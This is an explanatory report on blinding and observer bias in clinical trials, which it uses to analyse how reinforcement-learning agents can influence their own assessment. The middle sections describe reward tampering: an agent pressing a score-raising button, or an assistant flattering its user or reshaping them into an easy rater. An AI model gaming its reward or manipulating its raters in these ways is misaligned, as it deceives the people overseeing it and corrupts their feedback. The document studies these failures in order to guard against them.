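# Keeping an agent from influencing its own assessment: what blinding in clinical trials teaches

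## What blinding is, and what it means for an agent to influence its reward

Blinding, also called masking, means keeping people involved in a clinical trial from knowing which patients received which treatment. Trialists use it because someone who knows the treatment may record a result that fits their expectations, even without intending to deceive. A related problem arises in artificial intelligence, where developers train many systems on scores that people or programs give to the systems' behaviour. A system can get a higher score either by doing better work or by influencing the scorer. Medical researchers have dealt with assessors whose judgement can be influenced for over a century, and they have measured how much this influence distorts results.

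Suppose that in a trial of a new wound dressing, half the patients get the new dressing and half get the old one. After two weeks, a doctor records whether each wound has healed, but some wounds are hard to judge. A doctor who knows which patients had the new dressing, and hopes that it works, may call the doubtful wounds healed in that group and unhealed in the other. The record then favours the new dressing even if both groups healed equally fast. A similar situation arose in the *Prospective randomised controlled trial of Algisite™ M, Cuticerin™, and Sorbact®*, which compared three dressings for the wounds left when surgeons take skin for grafts in children. An identical outer layer hid the dressing until the first change. After that, the surgeon judging the wound in the clinic could see which dressing the child had. Three surgeons also scored photographs later, but surgeons occasionally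 recognised one of their own patients' wounds or the imprint of a dressing.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical automated personal assistant. Its designers regularly ask the user how satisfied he is and train the assistant to make his reported satisfaction as high as possible. The assistant may get better at its job, but it may also learn to change the user into someone who gives high ratings readily or whose wishes are easy to meet. Both would raise the ratings, which are the only information the training process uses.

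### Random allocation, and who can be blinded

To make the comparison fair, a randomised trial assigns treatments by chance before anyone judges a wound. Each patient has a known probability of receiving each treatment, and nobody can predict the draw. Chance tends to spread the factors that affect healing evenly across the groups, including factors nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the groups then points to the treatment or to luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference to expect from luck alone.

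The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, does not accept allocation by date of birth, hospital number or alternation as random. Staff can work out what the next patient will get, and a doctor who knows that the new dressing comes next can save that place for someone with a small, clean wound. The doctor can do the same with a truly random list if they can read it. Trials therefore use allocation concealment, which keeps the person enrolling patients from learning each patient's assignment until that patient is in the trial. Lang and Stroup (2020) point out in *Who knew?* that readers often confuse this with blinding. Allocation concealment is always possible and ends at assignment, which is when blinding starts. Blinding is sometimes impossible. For example, participants in a trial comparing the pain of drawing blood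 from the ear and from the thumb can tell where the needle went in.

Several kinds of people can distort a trial's result if they know who got which treatment. Patients may report feeling better because they know they got the new treatment. Staff who collect the measurements may repeat a reading that looks abnormal, or encourage one group more than the other during a test of strength. The outcome assessor, meaning the person, committee or program that records how well a patient turned out, may resolve doubtful cases in favour of one group. Statisticians can pick the time point at which the favoured treatment looks best. Lang and Stroup count eleven groups or individuals whom a trial could blind, including the pharmacists and the writers of the manuscript. Trialists can also withhold other information, for example by not telling a radiologist what the trial is about.

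This is why readers learn so little from the phrase "double-blind". Eleven groups make 55 possible pairs. In one survey that Lang and Stroup cite, 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of people they thought the phrase covered. The CONSORT commentary describes a study of 200 trials reported as double-blind, whose authors, when asked, named 18 different combinations of groups they had blinded. About one trial in five had not blinded the patients, the care providers or the data collectors. Both works recommend that authors drop the label, or at least never use it alone, and state who did not know what.

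The assessor matters most for this report, and trialists can often blind the assessor when they can blind nobody else. A British trial of the 1940s compared bed rest alone with bed rest plus streptomycin injections as treatments for tuberculosis. The researchers thought it unethical to inject patients with a placebo, so patients and their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The doctors who read the chest X-rays did not know who was getting it, according to a history of blind assessment in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of fair tests in medicine.

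That history reaches back to 1784, when a French royal commission blindfolded people to test the "animal magnetism" of the healer Anton Mesmer. The modern practice owes more to Adolf Bingel, a German hospital physician. In 1918 he reported a trial that alternated between two treatments for diphtheria, giving 471 patients antitoxin serum and 466 ordinary horse serum. He used cover names so that his assistants wouldn't know which serum was which. Ulrich Tröhler, in the James Lind Library, quotes Bingel's reason for this "blind" method: "The therapeutic optimist very easily sees improvement, and the sceptic sees nothing." In 1932 Paul Martini set out such precautions in a textbook, with rules for matching the shape, colour and taste of the treatments being compared. The book had little effect on practice at the time, as Susanne Stoll recounts in the James Lind Library's *Paul Martini's Methodology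 of therapeutic investigation*.

### Observer bias and performance bias

The doctor who calls doubtful wounds healed produces observer bias, a systematic error in recorded outcomes that comes from the assessor's knowledge or expectations. The wounds themselves are unaffected. Performance bias changes the outcome itself, because people who know the treatment behave or give care differently. A nurse who thinks poorly of the old dressing may clean the wounds under it more often, and a patient who knows he got the old dressing may buy an ointment. These wounds then heal at a different speed because of the cleaning or the ointment, not the dressing.

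The distinction determines what a precaution can achieve. If a stranger who knows nothing of the trial judges photographs of the wounds, the doctor's hopes no longer affect the record, but the nurse's extra cleaning still does, because an impartial assessor will accurately record its effect. To prevent performance bias, a trial has to blind the patients and the staff who treat them. Death leaves almost no room for biased assessment, but Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, note that other treatments given alongside can affect even the time of death, so knowledge of the allocation can still do harm. One person can also be the source of both biases. A patient who rates his own pain is both a participant and an outcome assessor, a case that the guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explicitly includes.

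The vocabulary is not settled. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter of the handbook for systematic reviews in medicine, uses "detection bias" for systematic differences in how a trial determines outcomes, which includes observer bias. A later version of the risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, which produces the handbook, replaces the established names with "bias in measurement of the outcome" and "bias due to deviations from intended interventions". The new names are clumsier but make it clearer where in the trial the bias occurs.

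Even an apparently simple judgement, such as whether a wound has healed, leaves room for disagreement. The *Pilot feasibility randomized clinical trial of negative‐pressure wound therapy versus usual care* tested a suction treatment on 40 patients with open surgical wounds. Blinded assessors looked at the last photograph of each wound and judged eight wounds healed. The investigators had recorded seven of those as healed, along with three others on which the blinded assessors were unsure or could not agree. Poor photographs explain some of that uncertainty, so the three wounds are not a measure of anyone's bias, but three doubtful cases are a lot in a trial with about ten healed wounds.

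### Measuring the distortion

To put a number on observer bias, researchers compare the treatment effect that non-blinded assessors found with the effect that blinded assessors found. They need a measure of effect first, and for outcomes with two possible values the usual one is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Cochrane's *Dichotomous outcomes* (2022), a set of training slides, has a small example in which 2 of 10 treated patients and 5 of 10 untreated patients have the event. Let the event be a wound that has not healed:

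odds ratio = (2 ÷ 8) ÷ (5 ÷ 5) = 0.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means the bad outcome was less common under the new treatment. Here the odds ratio is 0.25, but the treated patients ran two fifths of the risk, not a quarter, because the risks are 20% and 50%. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that people often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of risks, which makes treatments look stronger than they are.

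Now suppose that those figures came from a doctor who knew the treatments, and that a blinded assessor looks at the same twenty wounds. The assessor agrees about all of them except one, and finds three unhealed wounds under the new dressing instead of two. The blinded odds ratio is (3 ÷ 7) ÷ (5 ÷ 5), or 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) divides the non-blinded figure by the blinded one:

ROR = 0.25 ÷ 0.43 = 0.58

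When the event counted is a bad outcome, an ROR below 1 means that the non-blinded estimate favours the treatment more. If the event were healing, each odds ratio would become its reciprocal and the same bias would give an ROR above 1, so interpreting an ROR requires knowing which event the study counts. In the example, one wound moved the ROR from 1 to 0.58 because the trial was tiny. Researchers therefore pool RORs from many trials. For subjective two-valued outcomes, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an ROR of 0.64, from a single study of this kind.

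Such pooled figures often come from a meta-epidemiological study. This kind of study takes many meta-analyses, each combining trials of one treatment question, and compares the trials that have some design feature with those that lack it. The trials being compared have different patients and doctors, whereas the twenty wounds above were each judged twice. An ROR can come from either design, but the two are not equally strong evidence about assessors.

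Many outcomes are scores on a scale, and different trials use different scales for the same thing. The standardised mean difference gets around this by expressing the difference between two groups' average scores in units of the scale's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. Another set of training slides from Cochrane has an average irritability score of 20 among people given caffeine and 33 among people given decaffeinated coffee, with a standard deviation of about 8.85 for the two groups together:

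standardised mean difference = (20 − 33) ÷ 8.85 = −1.47

To measure observer bias in outcomes scored on a scale, researchers subtract the blinded standardised mean difference from the non-blinded one. A result of 0 means no difference between the two. A weakness of this method is that it assumes a wider spread of scores in one trial reflects a different scale rather than a more varied group of patients.

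### How an agent learns from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. In each round, the agent takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely and actions followed by low rewards become less likely. After many rounds, the agent mostly takes actions that have led to high rewards. The reward is one form of feedback, which here means any signal used for training, including a user's rating.

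Designers give an agent a reward signal that is supposed to track the task, rather than the task itself. In a board game the two hardly differ, because the rules fix who has won and no move can change the scoring. Standard algorithms assume that the reward is secure in this way. But when an assistant works among people and computers, the user's opinion, the form that collects it and the file that stores it are all parts of the world in which the assistant acts.

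Reward tampering means raising the recorded feedback by changing the process that produces it, without doing the task better. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an agent that can press a button to add to its score. If doing the task earns 1 point, and pressing the button earns no points but adds 10 to the recorded score, a standard algorithm, which selects for the highest recorded reward, will favour the button. Their formal model of corrupted feedback separates the feedback the user gives from the feedback the agent observes. Tampering requires only that the agent can affect the feedback and that training rewards it for doing so. The agent doesn't need to want to cheat or know that a rater exists.

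Pleasing a rater is a less clear-cut case than pressing a button. If months of flattery have made a user easier to satisfy, this is tampering, because the user who gives the feedback is part of the process that produces it. But an assistant may also hit on confident phrasing that the user has always overrated, which exploits the user's judgment without changing it. The score overstates the work in both cases, but protecting the rater from being changed would address only the first.

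### The same two paths in both cases

The trial and the agent have much the same structure when drawn as chains of cause and effect. AI researchers formalize such drawings as causal influence diagrams, but plain arrows are enough here.

| | Intended path | Path around the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | treatment → true outcome → record | treatment → assessor's knowledge → record |
| Trained agent | action → result → feedback | action → feedback process → feedback |

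People who read the trial record want to learn about the true outcome. Observer bias is whatever reaches the record by the other path, through what the assessor knows. Blinding the assessor removes the first arrow in that path, so the treatment no longer affects what the assessor knows. Performance bias is not in the table because it acts through the true outcome. The treatment affects what patients and staff know, which changes how they behave, and their behavior affects the wound.

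An agent can raise its assessment without improving its result, in ways that don't depend on what anyone knows. A reply can flatter a rater who has no idea which system wrote it, and a button that adds 10 points works whatever the rater knows. Hiding information from the assessor therefore prevents only part of what an agent might do.

The larger difference is that a drug does not change in response to its score. A tablet with a telltale taste gives away the treatment as much on the last day of the trial as on the first. People involved with the drug may have a lot at stake, and companies do choose among compounds partly by their trial results, but that selection takes years and acts on few candidates. Training selects the agent for high scores at every update, however it earned them. If some behaviour raises the score by swaying the assessor, the next version of the agent will show more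 of it. Trialists developed their precautions against leaks that don't change, and how well those precautions work against an agent that adapts to its assessor has yet to be tested.

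## How much unblinded assessors bias results: evidence from within single trials

The most direct way to measure observer bias is to have two people assess the same outcome in the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who does not. Some trials have done this, sometimes only to have the treating doctor's assessments as a backup if blinded ones went missing. Across 43 trials that allow this comparison, the non-blinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 29% lower than the blinded assessors', meaning the new treatments looked better to assessors who knew which patients received them.

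Meta-epidemiological studies compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. But trials that blind are often larger and better run in other ways, so a gap between their results could have many causes. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same wound within one trial, the patient, dressing, random allocation and care are the same. Performance bias, such as the effect of a nurse's extra cleaning, therefore affects both odds ratios alike. Apart from chance, any remaining gap must come from differences between the assessors in what they know, who they are or how they examine the patient.

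This design misses bias that comes from the patients. A patient who knows he had a new heart operation may describe his chest pain too optimistically to both assessors. His optimism then affects both assessments, so the difference between them measures only the bias that the unblinded assessor added.

### One trial with two sets of neurologists

The best-known example is a Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis. One group of patients received the drug cyclophosphamide into a vein, along with prednisone. Another took cyclophosphamide by mouth, also with prednisone, and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. A third had sham plasma exchange and placebo drugs. Two neurologists examined each patient at every assessment, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was receiving.

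Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (1994) compared the two sets of scores in *The impact of blinding on the results*. The neurologists who knew the treatments recorded a benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, while the blinded neurologists found no benefit from either treatment. Without the blinded scores, the trial would have appeared to support a treatment that did not work. Patients in the plasma exchange and placebo groups who guessed their treatment correctly fared about as well as those who did not, so there is no sign that patients' expectations produced the apparent benefit.

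The trial is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The non-blinded neurologists saw a benefit from only one of the two treatments, and in 2012 Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues pointed out in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that the finding was also inconsistent over time. Their analysis combined the two treatments and counted only whether a patient's disability had worsened by at least one point after a year. It gave an ROR of 0.81. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.40 to 1.61, so the data also fit no bias or bias in the other direction. Reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed the difference.

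### The current estimate

One trial of this size provides only limited evidence, so Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish researcher, and several groups of co-authors have spent more than a decade collecting such trials. The latest collection is *Empirical evidence of observer bias in randomized clinical trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025). They took trials from earlier reviews and searched six databases for newer ones, up to 2024. They included trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same outcome, and trials that divided their patients between two sub-studies, only one of which used blinded assessment.

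The researchers found 66 trials with 9,451 patients in 18 medical specialties. The main estimate, from 43 of these trials with 7,055 patients, is an ROR of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.92). The researchers had to estimate missing figures for the other 23 trials, and adding them made no important difference.

Suppose that a new dressing does nothing and half the wounds in each group stay open, so the true odds ratio is 1. With average bias, a non-blinded assessor would arrive at an odds ratio of 0.71, as if the dressing had cut the share of open wounds from 50% to about 42%. Many real treatments do no better than that. Non-blinded assessment is common. Hróbjartsson and his co-authors cite a study of orthopaedic trauma trials in which 90% had not blinded their assessors.

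Salazar and colleagues found more bias in trials of treatments other than drugs (ROR 0.62, interval 0.46 to 0.84) and in trials with industry funding (0.57, interval 0.37 to 0.88). Surgeons may believe in their operations, and an investigator working for a manufacturer may hope for a good result. But many trials of devices and procedures have both features, so these averages cannot separate their effects. The 2012 review found a similar contrast for funding, with an ROR of 0.51 in industry-funded trials and 0.88 in the rest, although the intervals overlapped. The update draws on the trials in the earlier reviews, so it does not confirm their findings independently.

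### Two-valued outcomes, scales and times

The earlier reviews are still worth reading because they give much more detail about individual trials and about the kinds of mistakes assessors made.

In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed trials whose outcomes had two values, such as healed or not healed. From about 4,000 search results they found 25 suitable trials, but only six had published both the blinded and unblinded assessments in a usable form. By writing to investigators and searching US Food and Drug Administration records, they obtained usable data for a total of 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most tested surgery or another procedure. The trials included tests of honey dressings for leg ulcers, laser treatment for angina and a bone-growth protein for broken shins. Often, an unblinded clinician inspected the patient in person while a blinded assessor judged a photograph. In the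 fracture trials, both assessors read X-rays.

The reviewers left out trials in which the two assessors could see each other's results, and trials in which the blinding had obviously failed, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in only one group. They also blinded the people who rated each trial for possible weaknesses, by giving them copies of the report with any comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out.

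In 15 of the 21 trials, the non-blinded assessors' odds ratio favoured the new treatment more than the blinded assessors' did. The pooled ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96). Restricting the analysis to the 12 trials with both assessments for each patient gave 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), which is closer to the current estimate. The exaggeration was 36% when measured with odds ratios but 22% with risk ratios.

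The four trials whose reports focused on observer bias had a milder ROR (0.84) than the others (0.59), so a few reports published because they found embarrassing bias don't seem to explain the average.

A year later, the same group's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that scored outcomes on a scale. Non-blinded assessors' estimates of the treatment's benefit were 0.23 standard deviations more favourable than blinded assessors' (interval 0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so non-blinded assessors exaggerated it by 68% (0.23 ÷ 0.34). That percentage is very uncertain (interval 14% to 230%), and it depends on how well the treatments work. The same 0.23 would add 29% to a large benefit of 0.8 and 115% to a small one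 of 0.2.

The two results are about the same size. A standard conversion multiplies a difference in standard deviations by π/√3, about 1.81, to get the logarithm of an odds ratio, which turns −0.23 into an ROR of about 0.66. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent, because seven of the 16 trials had also been in the 2012 review, including the multiple sclerosis trial and two trials of laser treatment for angina.

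The angina trials show how the bias can arise even when both assessors are cardiologists. The outcome was a grade from I to IV for how much the angina limited the patient. One cardiologist, who knew the treatment, interviewed the patient and chose a grade. Another, who did not know the treatment, graded the patient from an interview done by an assistant. In the larger of the trials, the estimated benefit was 0.55 standard deviations using the blinded grades and 1.17 using the non-blinded grades.

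*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covers outcomes measured as the time until something happens, such as a fracture healing or a disease worsening. The usual measure for these is the hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups. The review divided the non-blinded hazard ratio by the blinded one, so a result below 1 again means that non-blinded assessors favoured the new treatment. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with an ordinary control, such as a placebo or an established treatment, the result was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

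Four other trials showed the opposite pattern. They compared a new oral form of a drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous form. The ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), so non-blinded assessors favoured the control group, probably because doctors trusted a drip more than a tablet. If so, assessors favour whichever treatment they expect to work, which in most trials is the new one.

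Pooling all 11 trials gives 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which on its own would be weak evidence of any bias. The reviewers considered that average misleading because biases in opposite directions cancel out in it. Their objection is reasonable, but the figure of 0.73 depends on separating the retinitis trials from the others. The 2012 review more cautiously left its one retinitis trial in the average unchanged. Reversing that trial's direction would have moved the ROR from 0.64 to 0.57.

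### What the assessors got wrong

An assessor who favours a new treatment could score the treated patients too high, the control patients too low, or both. Hróbjartsson and colleagues counted the failures, such as unhealed wounds, that blinded and unblinded assessors recorded in the 21 trials in their 2012 review.

| | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by non-blinded assessors | Difference |
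|---|---|---|---|
| Treated groups | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control groups | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The non-blinded assessors were more generous than the blinded assessors to all patients, but much more so to the treated ones. The reviewers call the general leniency "optimism error" and the extra leniency towards treated patients "intervention preoccupation". Only the extra leniency biases the comparison between the groups much. Because control patients are also rated generously, an investigator who looks for a colleague's bias by checking for harsh ratings of the control group will usually find nothing wrong.

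### Why agreement between assessors is no protection

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and non-blinded assessors gave the same assessment for a median of 78% of patients. They disagreed more often about treated patients (a median of 28%) than about controls (16%). Yet in the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients, or two or three people, would have removed the bias by bringing the ROR to 1.

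These figures are compatible because most disagreements cancel out. If two assessors judge the same two doubtful wounds in one group, and each calls a different one healed, they disagree about both wounds but count the same number healed. The effect on the trial's result depends on how much the disagreements raise or lower the total in one group.

In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, a blinded assessor records 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls. A non-blinded assessor calls six of those 40 treated patients successes but agrees about everyone else.

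blinded odds ratio = (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.667

non-blinded odds ratio = (34 ÷ 66) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.515

ROR = 0.515 ÷ 0.667 = 0.77

The assessors agree about 194 of 200 patients, or 97%, but the bias is nearly as large as the average in the 2025 update. That bias could also change the trial's conclusion. If the treatment did nothing, luck would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the blinded assessments about 16% of the time, and one at least as large as in the non-blinded assessments about 2% of the time. Researchers would normally take only the non-blinded difference as evidence of an effect.

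Other patterns of disagreement have quite different effects in the same trial:

| How the non-blinded assessor differs from the blinded one | Agreement | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| Calls six treated failures successes | 97% | 0.77 |
| Calls three failures in each group successes | 97% | 0.99 |
| Disagrees about 22 patients in each group, half in each direction | 78% | 1.00 |

The rate at which two assessors agree therefore doesn't show whether one of them is biasing the result. An assessor can disagree with a colleague about more than a fifth of the patients without biasing it, or disagree about 3% of them and bias it badly. The same problem arises when someone checks an AI grader by having a second assessor score the same work.

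Researchers often judge a scale by a related number, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from differences between raters or other error. A value of 1 would mean that the raters always agree. The most biased trial in the 2013 review compared Artecoll, a long-lasting wrinkle filler, with collagen, using a six-point scale for facial wrinkles that had a high intraclass correlation of 0.87. After six months, three investigators who scored photographs without knowing the treatment found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations. The investigators who had given the injections scored the same patients in person and found a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations.

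Nothing was wrong with the scale, but a test of agreement measures only how closely raters match under the conditions of that test. Raters with no stake in the result may well match closely, but so can raters who all hope for the same result, because they are all wrong in the same direction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against treating good agreement as a sign of low bias, and against training non-blinded assessors to agree better instead of blinding them.

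A little evidence suggests that non-blinded assessors are less biased when several of them have to reach a joint verdict. In the one trial of 2012 that used a joint verdict, a comparison of maggots with a wound dressing for leg ulcers, the ROR was 1.06. That may be due to the joint verdict, to chance or to something else about the trial.

Some trials save resources by blinding the assessment of only a sample of patients and using those assessments to validate the rest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because the samples are too small to detect bias. In a sample of 50 patients, a net error of 3% is one or two people, too few to distinguish from chance.

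### Differences other than knowledge

Comparing the two assessors isolates the effect of blinding only if they differ in nothing except whether they know which treatment each patient received. In 16 of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, they also used different methods, such as a live inspection and a photograph. That could make their results differ even without bias. A photograph shows less than the wound itself, so people who judge photographs may make more random errors, which pull an odds ratio towards 1. The clinician at the bedside would then find a larger effect because they could see the wound better.

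Trials in which both assessors used the same method are the obvious test, but few exist. For two-valued outcomes, five such trials gave an ROR of 0.72, not far from the 0.61 in the other trials, but the interval was wide, from 0.27 to 1.92. For scales, the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations in the six trials with the same method (interval from 0.24 in favour of the treatment to 0.06 against it), compared with 0.30 in the ten others. The reviewers saw no clear sign that any of these differences between assessors had affected their results, but the figures for scales, at least, leave room for doubt.

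Two findings suggest that poor photographs don't fully explain the difference. First, if poor photographs had led blinded assessors to overlook healing at the same rate in both groups, the number of extra failures should have been roughly similar in groups of similar size. But the blinded assessors recorded 228 more failures than the unblinded assessors in the treated groups and 123 more in the control groups. The group sizes were somewhat unequal, but the gap seems too wide for that to explain. Second, in the multiple sclerosis trial, both the blinded and unblinded neurologists examined the patients in person, and they still reached different conclusions about plasma exchange.

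The reviewers judged that blinding might have been ineffective in six of the 21 trials. An assessor who has worked out the treatments should behave more like a non-blinded one, so the gap between blinded and non-blinded assessors in those trials ought to be small. Instead it was larger (ROR 0.40) than in the 15 trials where blinding had probably worked (ROR 0.81, 0.50 to 1.33). The reason is unclear, but those six trials may have differed in some other way, or the contrast may be chance. Either way, the interval for the other 15 includes 1, so the trials with the most trustworthy blinding do not establish the bias on their own.

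### How far the average applies

The reviewers scored each outcome for subjectivity from 1 to 5. In 2012, 2013 and 2025, they found no statistically significant link between this score and the size of the observer bias, though almost everyone expects more bias when an outcome leaves more to judgement. They also found no link between the size of the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial, or how much the outcome depended on what non-blinded patients said.

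This is weaker evidence against the expectation than it may seem, because the 2012 and 2013 reviews included no clearly objective outcomes, such as deaths or automated laboratory readings. They could only compare very subjective outcomes with moderately subjective ones. That comparison went the expected way. In trials that used measurement scales, the gap between unblinded and blinded assessments was 0.29 standard deviations in the 13 trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 in the three with moderately subjective ones. Three trials are too few to settle the matter, and the 2025 update has much the same problem, since 30 of its 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes.

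The mix of outcomes may also help to explain why another team found a smaller average bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three earlier studies that had compared assessors within trials, 83 trials in all, and got an ROR of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). The team had not limited their search to outcomes that call for judgement. They also combined the studies' averages, which gives the most weight to studies with narrow intervals. A study with an interval as wide as the 2012 review's could have supplied no more than about 3% of the weight, so the 0.86 must come almost entirely from other trials, and 0.71 is the better guide for subjective outcomes.

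The within-trial estimates come from an unusual set of trials, since few investigators pay for both blinded and non-blinded assessments. A doctor who knows that a blinded colleague will score the same patients may be more careful than usual, in which case ordinary non-blinded trials are more biased than these. But some investigators may have added blinded assessors because they expected bias, so ordinary trials could also be less biased. Comparisons between trials, such as the large MetaBLIND study, cover a wider range of medicine but give smaller and conflicting estimates.

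The results also vary widely between trials, with individual RORs from 0.02 to 14.4 in the 2012 analysis. Much of this variation is chance in small trials, but assessors differ too. Some have no preference, and others are so anxious not to favour the new treatment that they favour the control. An average over all assessors therefore understates the bias of those who do have a preference. For example, if half of the trials behind the average ROR of 0.71 had neutral assessors, the other half were all biased to the same degree, and both halves counted equally, the ROR in the biased half would be about 0.50.

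For this reason Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor. Dividing every non-blinded odds ratio by 0.71 would make good treatments look worse where the assessor was neutral, and would correct too little where the assessor was enthusiastic about the treatment. In the retinitis trials, it would push the result further in the wrong direction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend instead considering the whole range of possible bias, along with the type of outcome and any sign of what the assessors hoped for.

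## Why comparisons between trials give smaller and conflicting estimates

Few trials use both blinded and non-blinded assessors, so most research on blinding compares trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. One of the most careful of these comparisons found that non-blinded assessors made no difference on average, even to outcomes that require judgement. But a pooled analysis of a dozen such comparisons estimated that non-blinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by about 18%.

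### How a meta-epidemiological study works

Researchers start with a collection of meta-analyses and keep only those that include both trials with blinded assessors and trials with non-blinded assessors. In each one, they estimate the treatment's effect separately for the non-blinded and blinded trials and calculate the ROR from the two estimates. Then they pool the RORs across all the meta-analyses.

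Suppose that non-blinded trials of a wound dressing give an odds ratio of 0.64 and blinded trials of the same dressing give 0.80. The ROR is 0.80. Suppose also that for a back pain treatment the two figures are 0.55 and 0.50, so that the ROR is 1.10. Researchers average ratios on a logarithmic scale, so if both meta-analyses count equally:

pooled ROR = √(0.80 × 1.10) = 0.94

Comparing blinded with non-blinded trials only within each meta-analysis keeps the treatment question the same. A comparison across all trials would largely compare drugs with surgery, because a pill is easier to disguise than an operation. Matching by treatment question still leaves other differences. Investigators choose whether to blind the assessor, and those who do may also recruit different patients or keep better records. A meta-epidemiological study is therefore observational, even though patients within each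 trial are assigned to treatments at random.

### The results that shaped practice

Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, combined seven of these studies, covering 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. Trials that did not clearly report double blinding gave more favourable results than those that did, with an ROR of 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96). The ROR was 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) for subjective outcomes, while there was little sign of bias for deaths and other objective outcomes. This pattern is expected if blinding works by restraining people's judgement. Savović and colleagues concluded that assessments of a trial's risk of bias should take this pattern into account.

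Wood, Egger and colleagues had published a similar analysis in 2008, but *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* points out that the 2008 analysis used three of the same seven data sets. People sometimes cite the two papers as separate support despite this overlap.

Both analyses also relied on the label "double-blind", which can refer to many combinations of blinded people. An ROR of 0.78 for trials without the label could come from hopeful patients, attentive nurses or biased assessors. Savović and colleagues called for research that would separate these causes.

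### MetaBLIND

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) ran a study called MetaBLIND, which they reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Hróbjartsson, who led the within-trial reviews, was one of the investigators. They screened all 1,042 reviews that Cochrane had published or updated in about a year and included 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Two people independently judged from each trial's report who had been blind to the treatment. When a report was unclear about this, they wrote to some of the trial's authors.

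The investigators then ran five main analyses, which differ in whose blinding they examine and who determined the outcome. The intervals are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Group whose blinding differed between trials | Who determined the outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients themselves | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
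| Patients | Blinded assessors | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Staff giving care | The staff, through decisions such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Staff giving care | Blinded assessors or blinded patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Assessors | The assessors, using some judgement | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Only the last row concerns observer bias. Half of its 397 trials had blinded assessors and half did not, and on average the two halves found the same treatment effects. The investigators also scored how much judgement each outcome required. If observer bias were at work, the ROR should fall as outcomes require more judgement, but it was 0.94 for outcomes needing little judgement, 1.05 for those needing a moderate amount and 1.10 for those needing a lot. All three intervals include 1, so the results support neither the expected pattern nor its reverse.

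Moustgaard and colleagues also repeated the older comparison between trials with and without the "double-blind" label. For subjective outcomes that assessors reported, they got an ROR of 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44), against 0.78 in the 2012 analysis. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The 2012 figure includes outcomes that patients reported, which may explain part of the gap. But MetaBLIND's more precise definition of who was blind cannot fully explain its different result, because this comparison used the old definition.

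### The other estimates

In 2016, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* had already reported an ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) for assessor blinding, based on four between-trial studies. Those studies mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and two of them covered only newborns or children. The review's often-quoted ROR of 0.64 for subjective outcomes is the within-trial result from 2012. Because the two figures differ in both outcomes and method, comparing them cannot show that subjectivity explains the gap.

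Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 between-trial studies covering 1,579 trials and found an ROR of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), slightly further from 1 than their within-trial figure of 0.86. So comparisons between trials do not always give smaller estimates. But few of the studies they reviewed adjusted for other differences between blinded and non-blinded trials. They found only one adjusted estimate of the effect of assessor blinding on binary outcomes, which was MetaBLIND's 1.04.

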